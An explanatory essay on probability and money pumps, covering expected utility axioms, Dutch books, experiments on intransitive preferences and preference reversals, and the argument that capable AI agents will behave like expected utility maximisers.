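# Probability pumps: how inconsistent preferences over lotteries can be exploited, and what this shows about artificial agents

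## What a probability pump is

A probability pump is a series of offers, each of which an agent accepts because of its preferences over lotteries, that together leave it with a lower chance of the same prize, or with less money, and nothing in return. Decision theorists, who study how agents choose or ought to choose when they do not know how things will turn out, use such examples to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Some writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict that a capable enough artificial agent will lack those patterns, and will therefore behave as if it maximised a single quantity.

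The label "probability pump" is rare. The standard term is "money pump", which Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces to a 1965 text by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. The first example is ten years older: Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes printed it in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, an academic holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year, and the dean could instead arrange an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays a lot more, the associate post to the assistant one because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and the full post to the associate one for the same reason. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each switch. Three switches later the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. (Gustafsson finds it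 unclear whether the 1955 authors had exploitation in mind at all. They may only have meant that a person with these preferences would regret any choice among the three.)

The academic knows exactly what each contract brings. In a probability pump the agent trades chances, which takes a more exact vocabulary.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to 1. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one entry. Suppose there are three outcomes: a week in Rome, a book voucher, and nothing. Lottery L gives a 50% chance of Rome and a 50% chance of nothing. Lottery V gives the voucher for certain.

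A preference is a comparison between two lotteries. The notation A ≿ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≿ B but not B ≿ A, the agent prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them, written A ~ B.

A mixture is a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise. For example, a fair coin toss between L and V gives a 25% chance of Rome, a 50% chance of the voucher and a 25% chance of nothing. Decision theorists usually assume that the agent treats the two-stage lottery and its single-stage equivalent as the same.

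Now let a function u give each outcome a number, its utility. The expected utility of a lottery A is the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

EU(A) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over the outcomes o.

With u(Rome) = 1, u(voucher) = 0.4 and u(nothing) = 0, lottery L scores 0.5, V scores 0.4, and the coin toss between them scores 0.45. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent ranks lotteries by this score. The score measures utility, not money, and five million dollars need not have five times the utility of one million. An agent can therefore turn down a gamble with a higher average payout and still fit the theory.

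### The four axioms and their theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that the theory follows from four conditions on preferences, which must hold for all lotteries A, B and C.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
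- Independence: a preference between two lotteries survives when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p above 0 and up to 1.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others worse. If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.

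Independence is the least obvious axiom. Suppose the agent prefers L to V, but must now choose between them before a coin toss, getting its pick on heads and nothing on tails. Under independence it must still pick L, because the tails outcome is the same either way. Many people break this axiom in the choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Continuity rules out prizes that no chance of anything better could outweigh. In an example from the textbook *Game Theory* (2015), someone prefers $5 million to $1 million and $1 million to nothing. By continuity, there must be some probability below 1 of winning $5 million, and otherwise getting nothing, that is exactly as good to them as a sure $1 million.

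According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The proof shows how to construct utilities from an agent's preferences. With finitely many outcomes, the best gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, continuity and the other axioms guarantee a probability at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and having that chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise. That probability is the outcome's utility. The voucher's utility of 0.4 therefore means that the agent would swap it for a 40% chance of Rome, but not for a smaller chance. By independence, replacing every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent chance of the best outcome doesn't change the lottery's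 rank. Each lottery then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility.

This is a representation theorem. It shows that preferences obeying the four axioms can be reproduced by the average of some function u. The agent need not calculate u or know that it exists. Neither the axioms nor the proof involves trades, an exploiter or a loss, so a pump has to supply them. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) emphasizes that mathematicians can prove the theorem without substantive assumptions about agents, while money-pump arguments need such assumptions, which might be false.

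### The three parts of a pump

A probability pump has three parts. The first is an agent with preferences over lotteries. The second is a sequence of offers, each of which the agent accepts because of those preferences. The third is a loss by the agent's own standards, because it ends up with something it ranks below what it could have had by refusing every offer. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) write that such agents "give up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free".

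In the purest form of the pump, an agent holds a ticket with a 40% chance of a week in Rome. At those odds, it prefers Lisbon to Rome, Oslo to Lisbon, and Rome to Oslo. A trader swaps the Rome ticket for a Lisbon ticket, then the Lisbon ticket for an Oslo ticket, both at 40%. The trader then offers a 39% Rome ticket for the Oslo ticket. If the agent prefers Rome to Oslo strongly enough to give up a percentage point, it accepts. Its chance of the week in Rome has fallen from 40% to 39%, and no money has changed hands.

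The phrase "with a percentage point to spare" relies on an assumption that Gustafsson makes explicit: whenever an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. He calls this version a "souring" of X, which is a lottery just like X except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. Without this assumption, an agent could escape every pump by never paying anything for what it prefers. An agent might also care only about things that come in whole units, such as coins of the smallest denomination, so that no smaller fee is possible. For that case, Gustafsson has the agent accept a chance of paying the fee, so that it gets X with some probability and the soured X otherwise. The exploiter then collects only some of the time but risks nothing. The 39% ticket is similar, since it is equivalent to getting the 40% ticket with probability 0.975 and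 nothing with probability 0.025.

Gustafsson also requires the agent to know the whole decision problem in advance, including every later offer. Without this condition, a swindler with private information could exploit a perfectly rational agent, which would show nothing about the agent's preferences. But an agent that sees all three swaps coming can work out that they lead to the 39% ticket, and may turn down an early swap that it would otherwise have accepted. Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the standard three-swap version, so the Rome example illustrates the definition but would not convince a careful opponent. He builds other sequences to exploit agents that look ahead.

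Pumps also differ in whether the exploiter can run them again. Armstrong, in *Money pumping* (2009), calls a pump "strong" if, before any lottery is resolved, it returns both parties to exactly the assets and lotteries they started with, apart from the fee. The exploiter can then start over. The Rome pump is strong, so the trader can repeat it from 39%, as long as the agent keeps the same cycle of preferences at the lower odds. A "weak" pump returns the agent to the position it would have been in had it never traded, apart from the fee, but some of the lotteries have been resolved by then, so the exploiter gets only one fee per set-up.

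Armstrong shows that for an agent with complete preferences that do not change with the wording of the offer, immunity to strong pumps is equivalent to transitivity. If the preferences are also transitive, immunity to weak pumps is equivalent to independence. To see how a weak pump works, suppose the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and D at least as high as C, but prefers the mixture pA + (1 − p)C to the mixture pB + (1 − p)D. The agent holds the second mixture. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to exchange it for the first, and the agent pays a small fee to accept. After the draw, the agent holds either A or C, and the exploiter offers B for A or D for C. The agent accepts again and ends up with what it would have had without trading, minus the fee. Armstrong adds that an agent that violates independence can still foresee the second offer and act as if it satisfied independence.

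### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable given the agent's stated probabilities, that loses money however events turn out. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 60% to heads and 70% to tails. It will then pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. If it buys both, it spends $1.30 and gets back $1, losing 30 cents whichever way the coin lands. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the same example with apples. The agent is offered a trade of one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails. By its stated probabilities, the promise is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and ends up with 0.8 apples either way. Accepting is a dominated strategy, which means that some other available strategy (here, keeping the apple) is at least as good in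 every case and better in at least one.

This agent's mistake is in its probabilities, which add up to 130%. An agent in a probability pump can have the right odds and agree with everyone else about them. Its mistake is in how it ranks lotteries whose odds it knows. A Dutch book also differs in not needing a sequence of trades, since the agent can buy both tickets at once. Gustafsson nevertheless counts Dutch books as money-pump arguments about degrees of belief.

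The theory of Dutch books is older and tidier than that of pumps, and part of it bears on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the Dutch book theorem, which is that for any betting odds that break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those odds guarantees one side a loss. Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief that avoid this "coherent", and the word is now also used for preferences. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, that no such set of bets exists at odds that obey the axioms, given some restrictions on which bets count. The converse matters because obeying the axioms would be poor protection if people who obeyed them could be made to lose money too. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that anyone who treats a money pump as a sign of irrationality needs an analogous result for preferences.

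### Losing probability and losing pennies

Most examples in the literature end with the agent a few cents poorer, and a reader may fairly ask why it should mind. Gustafsson agrees that an agent that does not care about having more money does nothing irrational when it gives money away. Yudkowsky answers the same worry by letting the penny stand for time the agent wastes going in circles. The agent could have used that time to get something else it wanted, and no one else gains the time it loses.

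A loss of probability answers the question more directly than a loss of money. The analyst has to assume that the agent values money, whereas the chance of the prize is already part of the agent's own preferences. An agent that wants the week in Rome has, on the face of it, a reason to prefer a 40% chance of it to a 39% chance, and the example requires no other assumption. This suits artificial agents in particular, because a program that plays a game may have no use for money but does have a chance of winning.

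*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) considers lotteries that offer a chance p of a best prize with utility 1 and otherwise a worst prize with utility 0. The expected utility of such a lottery is p. So when the Rome ticket drops from 40% to 39%, the agent loses exactly 0.01 of utility on the scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern construct in their proof. This loss can be measured without converting between money and holidays.

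This assumption is weaker than the one about money, but someone who enjoys suspense might still prefer a 50% chance of a prize to a 90% chance. Gustafsson's framework handles this case by defining a final outcome to include everything the agent cares about, including suspense. A suspenseful win and a dull win are then different prizes, so trading the 90% chance for the 50% chance no longer lowers the probability of the same prize. Nobody can therefore identify a pump from the odds alone, without knowing what the agent counts as the same prize.

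### The coherence argument

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent should, or will, satisfy the axioms because violating them leads to dominated strategies. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) splits the classic version into two steps, that cyclic preferences lead to exploitation and that being exploitable is irrational, and notes that critics have disputed both. The version about machines replaces the second step with a prediction. In a summary of Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Riley Harris lists three claims that would make the behaviour of future AI predictable: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected utility maximisers do. Harris cites Steve Omohundro's 2008 work for the underlying idea and reports that Bales rejects all three claims.

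The argument is easier to test if we split it into smaller parts. Here, "learned system" means an artificial agent whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a utility function written by its designers.

1. If an agent's preferences over lotteries violate any of the four axioms, there is a possible sequence of offers, each acceptable by those preferences, that leads it into a dominated strategy, even if it knows the whole sequence in advance.
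2. No such sequence exists for an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms.
3. A sufficiently capable learned system will not pursue dominated strategies, because training, competition or its own efforts at self-correction will have removed whatever leads to them.
4. So the preferences of such a system will satisfy the four axioms.
5. So, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it will choose as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

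Premise 1 combines four premises, one for each axiom, and some are better supported than others. Gustafsson believes he has compelling money-pump arguments against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he claims only something that is almost a money-pump argument. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the argument for independence assumes both, and the argument for continuity assumes the other three axioms. If the argument for completeness fails, the later arguments lose a premise.

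Critics have claimed that even expected utility maximisers lose in infinite series of trades, which would be a problem for premise 2. Gustafsson replies that they avoid these losses if they use foresight.

There is also a gap between premises 1 and 3. Premise 1 concerns offers that someone could make, while premise 3, on its most natural reading, concerns offers that the system actually meets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the corresponding difficulty for Dutch books: an agent with incoherent beliefs may never meet a clever bookmaker, may decline to bet, or may end up on the winning side of the same bets. A learned system could likewise have pumpable preferences for as long as it is in use without anyone pumping it. Premises 1 and 3 therefore lead to line 4 only if training removes weaknesses that nothing in training exploited.

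Yudkowsky's conclusion is more guarded than line 5. He concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, and he describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. He expects that a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence would, by default and at least approximately, look to humans like an expected utility maximiser as long as they could not see it running in circles. Even if line 5 is true as stated, it does not specify the agent's utility function. An agent that wants Rome and an agent that wants Oslo can both satisfy all four axioms, so predicting what either will do requires further evidence about what it wants.

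## Cyclic preferences over gambles

The oldest pump exploits cyclic preferences, and five gambles from a psychology experiment are enough to work through an example in full. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) asked Harvard undergraduates to choose between pairs of these gambles. Each gamble pays a cash prize or nothing. Across the five, the prize falls as the chance of winning rises, but slowly enough that the average payout also rises.

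| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose an agent chooses between two gambles by taking the one with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than 1/24. Otherwise, it takes the one with the larger prize, or the one with the better chance if the prizes are equal. This agent prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but it prefers e to a.

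The following trades are an illustration; Tversky never offered them to anyone. The agent starts with e, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A trader offers d in exchange. The agent ignores the 1/24 difference in chances and accepts because the prize is 25 cents larger. For the same reason it swaps d for c, c for b, and b for a, which leaves it with a 7/24 chance of $5.00. The trader then offers a 109/240 chance of $4.00. This is 39/240 higher than the agent's current chance of 70/240, a difference too large for it to ignore, so it accepts. The agent began with a 110/240 chance of the same $4.00, so it has lost a 1/240 chance of the prize, worth about 1.7 cents on average.

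The trader can repeat the cycle a limited number of times. Each round lowers the $4.00 ticket's chance of winning by another 1/240, and the agent accepts the last swap only while that chance exceeds the $5.00 ticket's 70/240 by more than 10/240. In the 29th round, the agent accepts a $4.00 ticket with a chance of 81/240. In the 30th, the trader offers 80/240, and the agent ignores the difference and keeps the $5.00 ticket. A trader who stops after 29 rounds has cut the agent's chance of winning $4.00 from about 46% to about 34%. The number of rounds depends on the threshold. An agent that ignores differences of up to 38/240 completes only one.

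An agent that gave each gamble a score and took the higher one could not cycle, because numbers don't. Tversky traced cycles to a different procedure, in which the agent compares two options feature by feature and adds up the differences. For gambles with a chance x₁ and a prize x₂, it ranks x at least as high as y when

φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + φ₂(u₂(x₂) − u₂(y₂)) ≥ 0.

The functions u₁ and u₂ turn chances and prizes into subjective values, and φ₁ and φ₂ determine how much a difference of a given size counts. Tversky proved that with two features, such preferences are transitive only if φ₁ and φ₂ have the same shape apart from a change of unit. With three or more features, every φ must be a straight line. The threshold rule violates the two-feature condition in an extreme way, because its φ₁ stays at zero for differences up to 1/24 and then jumps. Milder distortions also break transitivity,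 even in an agent that uses all the information it has.

### What Tversky's students did

Each card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so nobody could calculate an average payout exactly. Tversky expected this to make some students ignore small differences in chance. Eighteen came to a preliminary session, where he showed them the four neighbouring pairs and the extreme pair, a and e, three times each. He kept the eight who mostly chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and the better chance in the extreme pair. They came back once a week for five weeks and made 20 choices on each of the ten possible pairs, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering earlier answers. They played one of their chosen gambles for real money in each session.

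People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble he or she chose more than half the time. Six of the eight students had cyclic preferences by this standard, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky judged five of these results statistically significant. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, d over e 85%, and e over a 85%. Another student explained that he chose the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

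Tversky wanted to know whether stable cycles exist at all, and he could screen participants without undermining that test. But because of the screening, the figure of six out of eight does not estimate how common such cycles are. When he tested 36 other students in a single session, 13 met the screening criterion with these gambles, and only 6 did when he doubled the steps in probability.

Tversky also doubted that the students were irrational. Working out the full value of every option takes effort, and a rule that ignores small differences usually gives about the right answer. The rule fails when someone has arranged the options to exploit it, as Tversky had. (It is an open question how often an artificial agent's training would contain such an arrangement.) Something similar can happen by accident. In Tversky's example, a car buyer starts with the basic model at $2,089 and agrees to one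 cheap accessory after another. At $2,593 the buyer may wish for the basic model back, although each addition seemed worth its price.

### Whether the cycles were real

A student who picks a over b in 15 trials out of 20 may always prefer a but sometimes choose b by mistake, or may prefer a on some occasions and b on others. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows how changes of mind can look like a cycle. In its example, an academic given two places to meet her student always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings over the week. In the long run she picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. But on any given day she ranks the places by distance, so her preferences that day cannot form a cycle.

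There is a way to test for this. Write P(x, y) for the proportion of trials in which the person chooses x over y. If at every moment the person has some transitive ranking without ties, then for any three options

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The reason is that if two events have probabilities that add up to s, they must occur together at least s − 1 of the time, and whenever x ranks above y and y above z, x ranks above z. Tversky's first student chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the limit of 1. But 20 choices per pair is a small sample, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that chance could easily account for this student's results. Only one of the eight students violated the inequalities by a statistically significant margin. Iverson and Falmagne had already corrected a fault in Tversky's own significance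 test in 1985, which left one significant cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* counts more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, and fewer than 25 of the correction.

Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. They raised the prizes to their equivalent in 2007 dollars and added two sets of gambles, one with equal average payouts and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only one student significantly violated the inequalities, and did so in both sets of cash gambles. Two significant results in 54 tests are fewer than we would expect from chance alone, but chance is a somewhat less convincing explanation because both came from the same person.

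A person can pass the test without having transitive preferences. Someone who has a cycle in one direction half the time and the reverse cycle the other half would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time, which comfortably satisfies the inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but prefer the transitive account because it is simpler. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson favoured Tversky's conclusion, but did not allow for people whose rankings shift from one trial to the next.

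Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found better evidence for cycles using new gambles, starting from a mathematical puzzle about three independent investments. The first yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million. The second yields $3 million for certain. The third yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. The first has a 2/3 chance of paying more than the second, the second has a 2/3 chance of paying more than the third, and the third has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the first. Someone who prefers whichever investment in each pair is more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences, even with a clear goal and no mistake about the odds.

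Butler and Pogrebna used this puzzle to design eleven sets of three gambles for 100 Warwick undergraduates, whom they did not reward for picking winners. One set offered a 2/3 chance of £15 and otherwise £3; a certain £10; and a 1/3 chance of £27 and otherwise £5. About 60% of the students made cyclic choices in this set, and a similar share did so when asked again. Random switching between transitive rankings produces cycles at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%. The rates in the other ten sets ranged from 4% to 35%, so the study is strong evidence of cycles over one well-chosen set of gambles but weak evidence that they are common. The debate now also covers mechanisms. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares accounts in which a strong feature can make up for a weak one with accounts, like the threshold rule, in which it cannot.

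### An agent that sees the loop coming

An agent with foresight can escape this pump, as it can the three-swap Rome pump. Frederic Schick raised this objection in 1986. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz works out what such an agent would do by backward induction, which means settling the last choice first and using the answer to settle the one before it.

If the trader leaves for good at the first refusal, the threshold agent can work backward from the fifth offer, where it would swap a for the 109/240 chance of $4.00. At the fourth offer it would hold b and know that accepting leads to the 109/240 ticket. The ticket's chance of winning is 29/240 higher than b's, so it would accept. At the third it would hold c, and it would accept for the same reason, since the difference is 19/240. At the second it would hold d, and the difference is only 9/240. The agent ignores a difference that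 small, so it prefers d for its larger prize and refuses. It can therefore safely accept the first offer, and it ends up with d, which it prefers to e. In some versions of the pump a foresighted agent refuses the first trade, and in others it trades for a while and stops. Rabinowicz shows that it doesn't end up with something it ranks below its starting point in either case.

In 1997 he found a pump that works anyway. The trader makes a fixed number of offers, and if the agent refuses one, the trader repeats it in the next round. With five rounds, the result depends only on how many times the agent accepts. No acceptances leave it with e, one with d, two with c, three with b, four with a, and five with the 109/240 ticket. The agent prefers each of these results to the one before, so it will accept in the last round. In the fourth round it knows this, so it accepts then too, because accepting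 leads to one more swap in total than refusing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The agent therefore makes all five swaps, knowing where they lead, although refusing every offer would have left it with the 110/240 ticket.

The persistent pump needs several assumptions that the ordinary one doesn't. The agent has to know that the trader will come back and how many rounds there will be. It must also expect to follow its preferences at every later choice, including choices it could reach only by violating them. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), questions this last assumption. An agent that has just refused an offer it should have accepted has some evidence that it doesn't always choose as it should, and may stop trusting its own predictions. Dougherty accuses Rabinowicz of overlooking this, but the passage he quotes is about the ordinary pump, where it is correct.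 The difficulty is real for the persistent pump, however. Rabinowicz answers that in a short series, the agent can treat a deviation as an isolated mistake.

Dougherty's own pump does not rely on these predictions. His example uses three flavours of ice cream, but it carries over to the gambles. Suppose the agent owns all five tickets, and the trader makes five separate offers: a second d for its e, a second c for its d, and so on, ending with a 109/240 chance of $4.00 for its a. Accepting any one offer replaces a ticket with one the agent likes better, whatever it does about the others, so accepting is the dominant choice every time. After five acceptances the agent has the same five tickets, except that its chance of $4.00 has fallen from 110/240 to 109/240.

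Dougherty's argument needs two other assumptions. The first is that the agent's preference between two tickets doesn't depend on what else it owns. Dougherty admits that his argument doesn't apply to someone whose preferences cycle over single pints of ice cream but become transitive once there are two pints in the freezer. This is a serious restriction for gambles, because a person with five tickets may well consider the total payout rather than each ticket separately. The second assumption is that accepting or refusing one offer doesn't cause the agent to accept or refuse another. If refusing the first offer would lead the agent to refuse them all, it should compare refusing all five with accepting all five, and refuse.

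A resolute chooser looks at all the final results it could reach, picks one, and sticks to the plan that leads there, even when its original preferences would favour a swap along the way. Neither pump works on such an agent, provided it can pick a result. Rabinowicz points out that it may be unable to, because for every ticket in the loop there is another it prefers, and pairwise preferences alone don't determine a choice from the whole set.

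Rabinowicz also denies that being exploitable proves an agent irrational. Suppose a wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader can take money from their shared funds by dealing with whichever spouse wants the next swap, though neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks that one person at different times can be in the same position as the couple. This weakens the philosophical argument against cycles more than it weakens the prediction about machines, which doesn't depend on anyone being irrational.

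### Intransitivity without a cycle

An agent can also violate transitivity without a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose it holds a ticket with a 40% chance of the week in Rome, and it cares about differences of two percentage points but not one. It is then indifferent between 40% and 39%, and between 39% and 38%, but prefers 40% to 38%. Because it is indifferent at each step, it has no reason to accept either of the two free swaps a trader would need to move it from 40% to 38%.

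In a paper of 2010, Gustafsson turned this kind of pattern into a cycle by building bets out of the original options. In his construction, which Mongin sets out in his comment on it, the agent chooses between three bets on where a wheel will stop:

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 40% ticket | 39% ticket | 38% ticket |
| L2 | 39% ticket | 38% ticket | 40% ticket |
| L3 | 38% ticket | 40% ticket | 39% ticket |

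The agent is indifferent between the tickets that L1 and L2 deliver on red and blue, and it prefers L2's ticket on green. Gustafsson assumes a dominance principle, under which an agent prefers one bet to another if the first is at least as good on every colour and better on some colour that might come up. So the agent prefers L2 to L1. By the same reasoning it prefers L3 to L2 and L1 to L3, which gives the trader a cycle of strict preferences to exploit.

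Mongin finds two gaps in the argument. The first is that the agent may not believe that every colour can come up, whatever the trader says about the wheel. If it gives red no chance, L1 loses its only advantage over L3 and the cycle disappears. The deeper problem is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event occurs. Mongin imagines a climber who is choosing between three Alpine peaks for next year and doesn't yet know how fit he will be. In excellent shape he would find all three equally dull, and in poor shape equally horrible. He cares about the height of the peak only if he is moderately fit, and then only about large differences. If the bets are on his fitness instead of on colours, he has only one of the three strict preferences that the construction needs. Using a wheel instead doesn't help, because he remains uncertain about his fitness whichever colour comes up. Mongin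 concludes that the argument is valid but limited in scope.

If the odds are known and the three colours are equally likely, each bet gives a one-in-three chance of each ticket, and so a 39% chance of Rome. By the definition used here, the bets are then all the same lottery, and an agent that looks only at the odds will be indifferent between them. Such an agent avoids the pump by violating the dominance principle, so Gustafsson needs a separate argument for that principle.

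### Cycles too weak for any fee

The trader also needs a fee that the agent is willing to pay, and Gustafsson's fallback is to charge a small chance of paying one. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that a physical device has to produce that chance, which limits how small it can be. For example, no number of coin flips that anyone could perform would give a probability of one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write out. An agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A so weakly that it would not accept even the smallest chance of paying a dollar that anyone can arrange. It would still go round the loop for free as often as the trader liked. Whether a one-in-a-billion chance of paying $1 is low enough depends only on the agent's preferences.

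If such agents are possible, premise 1 has exceptions, since they violate transitivity but no available sequence of offers leaves them worse off. These exceptions are minor because, as *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* concedes, such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between A, B and C. The threshold agent, by contrast, ignores differences of up to 10/240, so the trader could have offered it the 81/240 ticket at the end of the first round, and it would have given up 29/240 of its chance in one go.

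## Bets priced one way and chosen the other

Tversky's students contradicted themselves across a series of choices. People can also contradict themselves by choosing one bet and then putting a higher price on the other. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted this pattern for pairs of bets like the following.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average payout |
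| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| $-bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

The P-bet has the higher probability of winning and the $-bet has the larger prize. Many people would rather play the P-bet, yet they demand more money to sell the $-bet. Psychologists and economists call this preference reversal.

### Three trades

Suppose someone prefers the P-bet but prices it at $3.90 and the $-bet at $7.00. These prices are invented, but $7.00 is not unreasonably high, since Lichtenstein and Slovic's first group priced $-bets $3.56 above their average payout. A trader who owns both bets makes three trades.

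1. The trader sells the $-bet to the subject for $7.00.
2. The trader swaps the P-bet for the $-bet, because the subject would rather play the P-bet.
3. The trader buys the P-bet back for $3.90.

The trader has both bets again, and the subject is $3.10 poorer without having played either. The trader can start over at once.

If a stated price means that the subject is indifferent between the bet and that much cash, the answers form a cycle:

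$-bet ~ $7.00 ≻ $3.90 ~ P-bet ≻ $-bet.

The pump also requires the subject to buy a bet at the price they gave for selling it. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked a second group for the most they would pay, the average bid for a $-bet was 4 cents below its average payout. Reversals were less frequent in this group but still common.

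Reversals in buying prices don't have to violate expected utility theory, as Lichtenstein and Slovic acknowledge. Paying for a bet lowers every outcome by the price, and a person may rank bets differently when poorer. But an expected utility maximiser with such prices can't be exploited by the pump. Suppose it would pay at most $5.00 for the $-bet and $3.50 for the P-bet, although it would choose the P-bet if both were free. Once it has paid $5.00 for the $-bet, it is as well off as if it had kept its money. It would refuse to swap, because it would then have paid $5.00 for a P-bet, more than the $3.50 it was willing to pay.

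### How often people reverse

In three experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic, students chose between the bets in a pair and later priced each bet separately. The last two columns give the share of choices that the students contradicted with their prices.

| Experiment | Students | Price requested | Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
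| I | 173 | selling, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| II | 66 | buying, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| III | 14 | selling, bets played for money | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they chose a P-bet. They also rated the strength of each preference, and the ratings were as high for choices they later contradicted as for the others, so indifference doesn't seem to explain the result.

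The third experiment was meant to rule out carelessness. Each student worked alone with the experimenter, who showed them every pair three times and reminded them of their first two answers before they gave the last. For the prices, the experimenters used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had devised in 1964. The student names a selling price, and a roulette wheel determines an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the student sells the bet for the offer, and otherwise plays it. The stated price affects only which offers the student accepts, so the best policy is to name what the bet is worth to them. Eleven of the 14 students still reversed at least some of the time.

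Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report reversals for bets that lose money on average as well as bets that gain it.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that better incentives would remove the effect, so in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) they repeated the experiment with stronger incentives and stricter controls. The effect persisted, and they reported that incentives made it stronger. Collins and James (2015) also describe it as robust to these changes.

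### Running the pump on people

After the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed their preferences and tried to get them to change their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter explained the three trades. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. The experimenter pressed harder the longer a student held out, so some students may have changed their answers just to comply.

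Lichtenstein and Slovic released a transcript of the pump being used on one student. He had chosen an almost certain win of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points all three times, but his final prices were 400 for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. Sarah Lichtenstein sold him the riskier bet for 550, let him swap it for the safer one, and bought that back for 401, a point more than he had asked. He lost 149 points in one cycle but still would not make his answers consistent.

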